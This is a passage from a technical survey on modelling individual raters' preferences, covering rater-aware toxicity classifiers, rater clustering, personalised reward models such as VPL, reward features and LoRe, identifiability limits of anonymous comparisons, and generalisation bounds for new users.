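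On part of the Kumar data, this model predicted individual labels with an F1 of 0.645. A model with a separate output for each rater reached 0.543, and one trained on majority labels from the text alone reached 0.486. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that the separate outputs were at a disadvantage because most raters had supplied only around 20 labels. The result still shows that when labels are this scarce, sharing information between raters through profiles can work better than learning each rater separately.

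The advantage over the text-only model depends heavily on the encoder, however:

| Encoder | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with profiles | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.710 |

With BERT and RoBERTa, profiles add about three points on toxicity and one on hate speech. The gains with Sentence-BERT are large mostly because the text-only model does so badly with that encoder.

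The experiment also doesn't rule out the name-tag effect. Although the test comments were new, most of the test raters had also supplied training labels, including almost all of those in the hate speech data and about two-thirds of those in the toxicity data. Scoring the other third of the toxicity raters separately would show whether profiles help with new people, but the paper gives only the combined result.

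Zhang and Çöltekin also report that raters with nearby vectors had the same level of education more than twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems of how education shapes judgement, because the model computes the vectors from profiles that include education.

### Smaller groups and targeted groups

If broad demographic groups predict little, combining traits may produce groups whose members have more in common. *Whose View of Safety? (2025)* measures this for people judging the safety of AI-generated images. It divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. Generation Z as a whole scored 1.03, while its White members scored 1.19 and its Black members 1.38.

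Combining demographic traits soon leaves few people in each group. Xu and colleagues count 2,535 combinations of traits in the Kumar data, or about seven raters per combination. Developers therefore need broad groups to get enough ratings to estimate a group's opinion. Using narrow groups is close to modelling individuals, so it might be better to use each person's ratings directly.

Group membership may matter more when a text concerns the group itself. The survey used a broad idea of toxicity and assigned comments at random, so most participants rarely rated attacks on people like themselves. Fleisig and colleagues looked only at ratings by members of the group a comment targeted. Using demographics and survey answers reduced the error for these people from 0.89 to 0.73, which is a useful gain but leaves a large error.

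*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A rule that assumes members are always stricter would therefore misrepresent many of them. A website that gave targeted groups more say would hide more comments about some groups and fewer about others. The researchers suggest that outsiders overestimate harm to some groups because Americans have a heightened sensitivity towards them.

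### Grouping people by how they rate

Developers can also group people by their ratings rather than by demographics. Belay and colleagues put raters who tend to agree into the same cluster and train the model on each cluster's merged labels. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

Each cluster has one vote in the final decision, however many labels it supplied. For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the 11 raters fell into clusters of three, three and five, which supplied 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 labels. The cluster with 7% of the labels has a third of the votes, so it decides the result whenever the other two disagree. If the other two agree on a different label, it loses, as a minority would in any majority vote.

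The number of clusters is somewhat arbitrary because it doesn't depend on how many distinct points of view the raters hold. Belay and colleagues base it on the smallest number of labels that any text has, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. Using three clusters could merge two minorities who disagree with the majority for opposite reasons. The method also can't distinguish careless raters from those with minority views, so careless raters still end up in a cluster and affect its labels.

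Agreement can be measured only between people who rated enough of the same texts. In the Kumar survey, the same five people rated each set of 20 comments, so a participant who rated one set shares comments with only four others. The method would have almost nothing to compare. Models with rater vectors avoid this problem because two people can have similar vectors without rating any of the same comments.

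Clusters of raters based on behaviour may have little to do with demographics. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) divides people who labelled tweets as sexist or not into three clusters. Among the English-language raters, 174 men and 174 women, cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Every cluster had nearly equal numbers of men and women, even though the subject was sexism. The sample may have been too small to detect weak associations, and the paper tested each trait separately. But it also cites earlier work in which demographics explained only about 8% of the variation in sexism labels.

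The researchers then trained one language model on each cluster and gave all three the same prompt, so that any difference in viewpoint had to come from the training labels. A tweet counts as sexist if at least two of the three models label it sexist. A website that filters comments separately for each reader could skip the vote and use the model for that reader's cluster.

A model that tunes to clusters of raters has to know which cluster a reader belongs to, and it can't place a reader who has rated nothing. Demographic questions take a minute to answer and require no ratings. This is why *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) still describes demographic groups as a useful proxy, although it acknowledges that people's rating behaviour and moral values predict their safety judgements better.

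## Reward models that depend on who is judging

A comment filter only needs to know whether a reader wants to see a comment. To train a chatbot for that reader, developers need a reward for every response it might give. They can get one by adding the person, h, to the reward model's inputs, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, h), the reward of response y to prompt x for person h. The Bradley–Terry formula then describes each person's choices separately:

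$$P(A \succ B \mid x, h) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,h) - r(x,B,h)\big)$$

A rater-specific reward model can rank A above B for one person and B above A for another. The rationality parameter cannot do this, because it changes only how reliably each person follows one shared ranking.

### Why strictness cancels out

Toxicity classifiers become more accurate by learning which raters are strict and which are lenient. A reward model trained on comparisons gains nothing from this. Suppose each person's reward is a shared reward s(x, y) plus a personal amount b_h, which is low for harsh judges and high for generous ones. When person h compares two responses, the difference in reward is

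$$[s(x,A) + b_h] - [s(x,B) + b_h] = s(x,A) - s(x,B)$$

The personal amount cancels out, so harsh and generous judges have the same probability of making each choice. It also cancels out if it varies with the prompt, as it would for someone who dislikes every answer about politics.

Now suppose people differ in scale, so that person h's reward is a_h × s(x, y) with a_h above zero. The difference in reward between A and B becomes a_h[s(x, A) − s(x, B)], which has the same sign for everyone. If the shared gap s(x, A) − s(x, B) is 1, someone with a_h = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time and someone with a_h = 2 picks it 88% of the time. Learning a_h therefore improves the predicted probabilities without changing which response the model ranks higher. It can still affect the chatbot, because doubling the reward in the formula for the ideal policy has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. A policy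 trained for someone with a larger a_h therefore moves further from the starting model.

Results from comment classifiers therefore may not carry over to reward models, where modelling individual raters can help only if they rank responses differently. Any gain the jury model got from learning how strict each rater is would disappear in comparisons, and the rater vectors of Mokhberian and colleagues would have no effect if the model's output layer is linear.

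### How much knowing the person can add

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work out the most a system could gain by knowing who is asking. They imagine a game in which a player picks one of two answers and scores a point if a randomly drawn person prefers it. Let z_h be the probability that person h prefers A. A player who must pick before seeing the person should always choose the answer with more support overall. A player who sees the person first can choose the answer that person is likelier to prefer. Writing E for the average over people, the second player does at least as well:

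$$E[\max(z_h,\, 1-z_h)] \;\ge\; \max(E[z_h],\, 1-E[z_h])$$

If 51% of people firmly prefer A and 49% firmly prefer B, giving everyone the majority's choice satisfies 51% of them, while giving each person their own choice satisfies everyone. Alternating between A and B in proportion to their support would not help, since each person would get the answer they don't want about half the time.

| Crowd | Satisfied by the pooled choice | Satisfied by personal choices | Gain |
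|---|---|---|---|
| 51% always prefer A, 49% always prefer B | 51% | 100% | 49 points |
| 60% pick A and 40% pick B, each with probability 0.9 | 58% | 90% | 32 points |
| 90% always prefer A, 10% always prefer B | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| Half pick A 95% of the time, half pick it 55% of the time | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Everyone picks A 58% of the time | 58% | 58% | 0 |

The gain is zero whenever everyone leans the same way, even if some lean more strongly than others. When everyone's preference is firm, the gain equals the share of people in the minority. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the system knows each person's probabilities exactly and can give each person a different answer. They also apply to a single pair of answers, so if people disagree about only one pair in ten, the average gain over all pairs is at most a tenth as large.

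### Separate models and identifiers in the prompt

The most direct way to build r(x, y, h) is to train a separate reward model for each person, using only the set D_h of comparisons that person made:

$$L_h(\theta_h) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D_h} \log\sigma\big(r_{\theta_h}(x,y_w) - r_{\theta_h}(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training a separate reward model for each person is the reward-model version of the ensemble that Davani and colleagues tested on hate speech. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that this approach would in theory personalise as well as possible if everyone supplied enough data. Other people's preferences can't distort a person's model, but the model has to learn even widely shared preferences from that person's choices alone. That may be feasible for paid raters, since the ten busiest in OpenAI's summarisation dataset supplied about 2,300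 usable comparisons each, but the 1,500 participants in PRISM held only about five conversations each. The developer must also store and run a separate model, or at least a separate set of adjusted weights, for every person.

A cheaper design trains one model on everyone's comparisons and puts an identifier such as "user 17" before the prompt:

$$r(x, y, h) = r_\theta([\text{ID}_h;\, x],\, y)$$

A reward model that receives a rater identifier can learn what makes answers good from everyone's comparisons and use the identifier to predict individual tastes. But it learns what an identifier means only from that person's choices, so it learns little about someone with few comparisons. If most pairs are uncontroversial, the model can also reduce its loss a good deal while ignoring the identifier. The identifier carries no information about someone absent from training, which matches what Orlikowski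 and colleagues found when they gave a model arbitrary rater numbers.

### A learned vector for each rater

Instead of an identifier in words, the model can receive a rater vector whose numbers it adjusts during training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build it from a part common to everyone, **e**₀, and a personal adjustment, **o**_h:

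$$e_h = e_0 + o_h$$

They describe two ways to use a person's vector **e**_h in a reward model. One places the vector in front of the prompt as if it were extra words, so it can influence how the model processes the whole text. The other sets the reward to **e**_h · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that the language model computes for a response. Because this multiplies the person's numbers by the response's, two people can rank the same responses differently. The reward features of Barreto and colleagues also take this form.

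The training loss counts every comparison twice, once with the rater's own vector and once with **e**₀ alone:

$$L = -\sum \Big[\alpha \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,h) - r(x,y_l,h)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,0) - r(x,y_l,0)\big)\Big]$$

Here 0 stands for an unknown person, and α sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. The shared part trains **e**₀, which is used for people who have no vector of their own. This part is the ordinary pooled loss, so a new person gets a model that still favours the majority.

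One variant uses fewer numbers per person by making each rater's vector a weighted mixture of K shared vectors. In the group's main experiment, each rater's "vector" consisted of ten vectors, each the size of a word embedding, or about 41,000 numbers in all. With five shared vectors, the model learns only five weights for each person.

Li and colleagues ran their experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely a response has become since training began. It equals β log[π(y | x, h) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

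Their most controlled test used the ten busiest raters from OpenAI's summarisation dataset but replaced the raters' real judgements, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The table shows how often the implicit reward was higher for the preferred summary.

| Accuracy for | Pooled | Own vector | Mixture of five | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
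| Known raters who prefer longer summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% | 82.3% |
| Known raters who prefer shorter summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 51.2% |
| New people | 55.4% | 55.3% | 54.6% | 55.0% |

Personal vectors raised accuracy for the minority without lowering it for the majority, both in the first test and with 40 raters, but they did not help with new people. Two shared vectors should be enough for two types of rater, so the results in the last column probably reflect a difficulty in training. Setting α to 1, which removes the shared part of the loss, slightly raised accuracy for known raters but made accuracy for new people fluctuate wildly during training.

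For the minority of three raters who preferred shorter summaries, the policy produced empty ones. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, since the simulated raters always preferred the shorter text. A real reader who likes short summaries would still want some words, so a reward model that predicts a person's comparisons well can still reward responses that person would dislike when the policy produces text unlike what they compared.

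The next test used six simulated users, each with one taste, such as answers a child could understand or answers in an unfriendly tone. GPT-4 judged between 8,200 and 9,400 pairs of answers for each user, then compared the resulting models on 50 instructions. The personal model beat a pooled one 91% of the time. It also beat the starting model 70% of the time when the starting model's prompt described the user's taste. Because GPT-4 both supplied the training data and judged the results, the test shows only that a vector can capture GPT-4's idea of a taste.

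To test on real people, Li and colleagues trained on PRISM and gave both the pooled and the personal models each participant's written profile. GPT-4o then judged 76 samples from ten known and ten new people, playing the part of each participant. The personal models won 62% to 66% of the time against the pooled one, but ties counted as wins for both sides, so 50% is not the break-even point. With 76 samples, chance could shift these rates by about 11 points either way. Li and colleagues don't report results separately for known and new people, although only the known ones had their own vectors. Without the written profiles, a personal model won 51% of the time on the same samples and 65% on a larger set of 256 samples from 70 people.

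### Inferring the vector from past choices

A learned rater vector belongs to one person and is useless for anyone else. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead train a network, the encoder, to compute a vector from a person's past choices. Variational preference learning (VPL) works as follows:

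1. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. The encoder reads several pairs that one person has judged, along with the person's choices, and combines them.
3. It outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector **z**, which is wide when the choices leave the person's tastes uncertain.
4. The reward model receives a sample of **z** and a new response, and outputs the reward r(x, y, **z**).

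Training adjusts the encoder q and the reward model together to maximise

$$E_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as this person's distribution moves away from a standard bell curve shared by everyone. This penalty makes the encoder less likely to memorise individual comparisons. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is. In principle, the method can also handle someone new who answers a few questions.

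Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users. In the Pets data, two users agree on their favourite and least favourite of four animals but disagree about the two in between. The other data come from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that GPT-4 has scored on several qualities. There, each user cares about only one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Test, with GPT-2 | Pooled | VPL |
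|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs on which the users disagree | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama-2-7B, accuracy for the two UltraFeedback users rose from 47.2% to 76.4% in a single run. These gains are so large partly because the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. When two users always choose opposite responses and count equally, no pooled model can exceed 50% accuracy. If only a fifth of all pairs were contested, a 25-point gain on those pairs would add five points to overall accuracy.

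VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers simulated careless raters by reversing a quarter of the answers from which it inferred **z**. With half reversed, the answers carried no information, and VPL did about as well as the pooled model. But every simulated user belonged to a type present in training, and Barreto and colleagues point out that the paper tested only known raters. The questions also came from a fixed set, as in a survey. Poddar and colleagues would like to infer preferences from ordinary conversation instead, and say that realistic data on diverse preferences did not yet exist at scale.

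For language, they measured only how well the reward model predicted choices. They trained policies in simulated control tasks, such as steering a point through a maze to the goal a user prefers, and found that the size of the learned rewards varied greatly with **z**. Their example compares rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 50 and 0, but these pairs differ only by a constant, which cancels out when the model predicts a choice. A change of scale that widened the gap from 2 to 4 would raise the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward option from 88% to 98%. For users who never contradict themselves, however, larger gaps always fit the data better, so the scale depends largely on when training stops.

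Their remedy replaces each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the outcome to others in the data. This keeps every user's rewards between 0 and 1, and it improved the policies. The new reward is the average win rate used in the Borda count, computed for a single user, so it depends on which alternatives are in the data.

### When the model ignores the hidden vector

The penalty in VPL's objective is zero if the encoder gives the same standard bell curve for every rater. If the reward model can predict most choices from the responses alone, training may settle on this solution, which leaves **z** with no information about the rater. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns VPL back into a pooled model. Kim and Kim (2026) observed it when they retrained VPL with newer language models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning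 from Human Feedback*.

To fix this, Kim and Kim give each rater an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse choice on every pair. If Ines always picks blunt medical advice over gentle, her opposite always picks gentle. An encoder that gives both of them the same vector has learned nothing about which they prefer. Kim and Kim add a loss that pushes the average of the opposite's distribution towards the mirror image of the rater's average, while keeping the spread the same. They also let the distribution take more complicated shapes and let the reward model vary how much it relies on **z**.

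| Language model | Test | Pooled | VPL | With imaginary opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pets | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback, two users | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback, four users | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback, two users | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback, four users | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

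With four users, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength tested. With two users, it did not collapse at the setting shown, and most of the numbers in **z** varied from person to person, but it was no more accurate than the pooled model. A developer therefore can't confirm that personalisation works just by checking that people have different vectors. The pooled model scored 62% with two users, far above the 50% that Poddar and colleagues reported, so the two test sets probably contain different shares of contested pairs, and their scores are not comparable.

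*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) proposes another variant, which describes each user by a distribution over shared patterns of preference and makes less confident predictions when the reward is uncertain. The paper reports higher accuracy for this variant than for both the pooled model and VPL.

### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

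All these designs require data that shows which comparisons came from the same person. A random code for each rater is enough, without names. Barreto and colleagues note that keeping such codes adds little to ordinary data collection. But many datasets lack them.

Without codes, very different crowds can produce the same data. In the A and B example, the divided crowd and the crowd of identical people both gave A 58% of the judgements. A third crowd, in which half the people pick A 96% of the time and the other half pick it only 20% of the time, would also give A 58%. No method can distinguish these crowds using only the 58% figure.

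*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves a general version of this. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings, in which a person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. If a population contains k types of people, each with their own rewards, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options aren't always enough to identify the types. Comparisons of a single pair therefore can't identify even two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the result to incomplete rankings. Adding more responses may not solve the problem if people still compare only two at a time. For instance, if people disagree only about A and are indifferent between all the other responses, every comparison with A comes out at 58%, every other comparison comes out at 50%, and all three crowds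 above still fit.

The theorem proves only that some mixtures are indistinguishable. But a fitted model doesn't show whether a different mixture would explain the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues cite a study that divided Irish voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. By this rule, four blocs require at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

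Longer rankings help because they link several choices to one person. Zhao and colleagues prove that two types of rater are identifiable from full rankings of four or more options. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking contained information about how one person's preferences were related, even without names. Splitting the rankings into separate pairs discards that information unless the developer records which pairs came from the same ranking.

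Another approach gives up on identifying types and estimates how much people disagree about each response. Distributional reward models, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for hidden context, output a range of rewards instead of a single number. In the version that uses a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

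where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. A large s marks a response that may divide people, but the model can't say who would like it. On the contested Pets pairs, Poddar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.6% for a distributional model, compared with 63.3% for the pooled model and 100% for VPL.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons don't fully determine these curves. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. Fang, Han and colleagues solve this by also collecting a coarse label for each response, such as bad, normal or good. If the borders between these labels are set at 0 and 1, the shares of people who rate a response above each border determine both r and s. If 84% rate a response at least normal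 and 50% rate it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4, so the response divides people much more.

On four datasets with divided preferences, the extra labels improved both the reward models and the responses chosen with them. However, these labels came from other reward models and language models acting as judges, not from people. A single bell curve also fits poorly when people form two opposing groups, because it puts most of them in the middle.

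In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) aim to serve individuals even though the crowd's data are anonymous. Their method, P3L, represents each recorded run of a simulated robot or car as a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected run's list from the preferred run's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to extract a few directions from these differences. A new user answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best predict those answers.

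This doesn't contradict the theorem, because P3L doesn't identify which types of people were in the crowd, and it uses very little information from the crowd's answers. Reversing an answer turns a difference **d** into −**d**, which lies along the same line, so the answers affect the directions only through the average that the analysis subtracts. When a crowd is evenly split, that average is close to zero, and the directions mostly describe how the runs differ. Nearly all the information about preferences then comes from the new user, whose answers are known to come from one person.

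P3L often predicted choices well without identities. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for one of four targets, it was right 93.5% of the time, about the same as a version that used identities to learn how to represent the runs. In a simulated kitchen, where each user wants the robot to do a different job, the policies trained on the predicted rewards did much worse without identities:

| Possible jobs | Accuracy: pooled | Accuracy: without identities | Accuracy: with identities | Robot succeeds: pooled | Robot succeeds: without identities | Robot succeeds: with identities |
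|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

With three jobs, the two versions of P3L differed by less than two points in accuracy, but the robot did what the user wanted more than three times as often with the version that used identities. Kalra and colleagues tested only simulated control tasks. Earlier work had applied the same idea to language models' representations of text, but mainly measured accuracy in predicting choices. The kitchen results suggest that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a chatbot trained on the rewards would give people the answers they want.

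## Adapting a reward model to someone new

Most people who use a chatbot have never rated anything in its training data, so they have no rater vector. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, and even PRISM had only 1,500. The developer can give a new user the pooled model or try to learn their tastes from a few comparisons. Someone might make 10 or 30 comparisons before using a chatbot, but few would make the thousands that OpenAI's busiest raters did.

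Variational preference learning adapts to a new person with a network that takes their past choices as input. Barreto and colleagues propose a simpler design, the reward-feature model, which represents each person by a short list of weights.

### Shared features and personal weights

In a reward-feature model, the reward of response y to prompt x for person h is

$$r(x,y,h) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

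The d features φ describe the response and are the same for everyone. The weights **w**_h record how much person h likes or, if negative, dislikes each feature. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the final layer of a language model with d outputs, one for each feature.
2. Train it on comparisons that carry a code for each rater, adjusting the network and all the raters' weights together.
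3. Freeze the network, which fixes the features.
4. Ask a new person to compare some pairs, and fit only that person's d weights.

Training finds the numerical features that best explain the raters' choices, so nobody has to name them. The last step is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Its loss has no local minima worse than the best solution, so the fit can't get stuck in one.

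Suppose training has produced two features, which happen to track how detailed and how warm an answer is. Omar, a new user, judges ten pairs in which one answer scores 1 higher on detail and the two are equally warm. He picks the more detailed answer seven times. In ten other pairs, one answer scores 1 higher on warmth and the two are equally detailed, and he picks the warmer one twice. The best-fitting weights are

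w_detail = log(7/3) = 0.85 and w_warmth = log(2/8) = −1.39.

In a new pair, A scores 0.5 higher than B on detail and 0.7 higher on warmth. The difference in reward for Omar is 0.85 × 0.5 − 1.39 × 0.7 = −0.55, so the model predicts a 37% chance that he prefers A. For someone with the same weight on detail but a weight of +0.5 on warmth, the difference is +0.77 and the chance is 68%. The model therefore ranks the two answers differently for the two people, although neither answer was in its training data.

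Real pairs of answers differ on many features, so a single choice is ambiguous. If Omar picks a detailed, cold answer over a short, warm one, he may like detail, dislike warmth or both. When a rater's choices are perfectly consistent, fitting also keeps increasing the weights, as in variational preference learning, so developers have to stop it early or penalise large weights.

### Why more raters matter more than more labels

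A model can do well on its raters and badly on everyone else. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on this gap for the case where m raters, drawn at random from the population, judge n pairs each. The gap is the difference between a model's average loss on those judgements and its average loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

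$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{3m}\left[\,g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

V_within measures how much the loss varies between comparisons for the same person, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. Only V_within is divided by n, the number of labels per rater, so extra labels from the same raters give more information about those raters but none about people unlike them. As n grows, the bound approaches a positive value, but it shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m as the number of raters, m, grows.

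For example, if V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.062 with 60 raters who judge 100 pairs each. If the same 60 raters judged infinitely many pairs, it would fall only to 0.061. If the original 6,000 labels came from 6,000 raters who judged one pair each, it would be 0.008. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is always lowest with one label per rater.

Separate outputs or reward models work best in the opposite case, with a few raters who have labelled a lot.

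However, the bound limits only the gap between two losses, and both could be high. One label per rater gives a good estimate of how well a model does across the population, but it can't show what any one rater likes. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to a model that adapts to each person by counting the fitting of the weights as part of the model. Each scored comparison then needs further comparisons from the same rater to fit the weights. If fitting takes ten comparisons, each rater must supply at least 11, and 6,000 labels would cover at most 545 raters.

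The bound also includes a penalty for flexibility when the developer chooses the best model from a large set. If everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between people can't be more accurate than a pooled one, and it may need more data to be as accurate.

### Simulated people with 13 tastes

Barreto and colleagues tested the design on simulated people whose tastes they could calculate exactly. Each person liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, including its length, its share of vowels, adverbs and alliterations, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. This allows 8,192 combinations of likes and dislikes. In the standard setting, each property appealed to 70% of the population.

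They trained reward models built on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Sixty simulated raters supplied the choices. The model had to discover its own features, usually 32 of them, without seeing the 13 properties. The researchers then adapted it to 500 new simulated people and tested it on new pairs:

| Comparisons from each new person | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
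|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

The pooled model scored 62.6% without any comparisons from the new person. Adaptation with five or fewer comparisons scored lower than that, so a developer would do better to keep the pooled model until the person has provided more. Most of the gain came by 30 comparisons, although the margin of error at that point was ±8 points.

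Accuracy for new people also rose as the number of raters grew from 20 to 100. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test its main claim in isolation, because the researchers kept the labels per rater roughly constant, so the total number of labels rose too. Each simulated rater made about 3,200 choices in training, far more than the one label per rater that is best under the bound.

Adapting only the last layer of the pooled model gave 62.9%, no better than the unadapted model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how people differ. The adapted model may also have done poorly because it had to fit 1,024 weights per person from ten comparisons, while the reward-feature model had to fit 32. More complicated networks did even worse, at 52% to 55%.

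Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were given ten of a person's choices in the prompt and predicted the next one about as well as chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and applied their own standards, which have little to do with vowels or alliteration. In a follow-up with a simulated person who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63% without examples and 62% with ten. The prompt probably contributed, because it asked for an impartial and objective judgement of quality and never said that the examples showed one person's tastes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what current models could do with a better prompt. Ignatev and colleagues also succeeded with ten examples per rater.

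Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the adapted rewards lead to better answers. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each prompt, and the pooled and adapted reward models were each used to select the response they gave the highest score. The simulated people preferred the adapted model's selection more often, and its lead grew with the number of responses to choose from. Selecting from a fixed list is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the language model can learn to exploit errors in the rewards.

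Another experiment used existing reward models in place of human raters. Eight public reward models judged the UltraFeedback pairs, and ten judged pairs from PersonalLLM, a dataset of prompts with responses from several chatbots. In each round, the reward-feature model trained on the choices of all but one, then adapted to the one left out using 50 of its choices. It matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The experiment included only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the gains apply to contested pairs.

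None of these experiments used a real person as the test user. The reward models that stood in for users were trained on pooled human judgements, so each represents the average of a group. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, whose tastes differ more. But real people may be less consistent than a formula, and their tastes may not be sums of features.

### LoRe and a formatting error

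Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, arrived independently at almost the same design and tested it on real people. They call the features basis rewards and require each person's weights to be at least zero and sum to one. The features are weighted sums of the numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response, and that model itself stays frozen. For new people, they reported these accuracies:

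| Data | New people | Comparisons from each | Pooled | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per known rater | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per known rater | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users were weighted averages of ten reward models, with non-negative weights summing to one, so they fitted LoRe's assumptions exactly. The new people in the Reddit data were 20 of the project's 40 busiest paid raters, so they represent a chatbot's users poorly. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents another adaptive method, splits the same two human datasets into known and new people in the same way.

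The PRISM result is the most striking, since four comparisons per person appeared to add ten points. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in Bose and colleagues' released code. It stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. In their runs, correcting the error cut accuracy on new pairs from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model without further training. They report that Bose's team confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected the published accuracies. The published PRISM figure was 71%, so these runs don't show how far it would fall, but LoRe's results are no longer good evidence that four comparisons are enough.

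Eldagla and colleagues then tested their own version, which splits each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal adjustment. They applied it to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The shared part predicted new choices about three points more accurately than the existing reward model. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The adjustments didn't improve predictions even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

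The result for new people was no better. The researchers learned the features from 140 people, then fitted adjustments for the other 60 using five to 50 comparisons per person. The adjustments were never more accurate than giving everyone the shared weights, and with five comparisons they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

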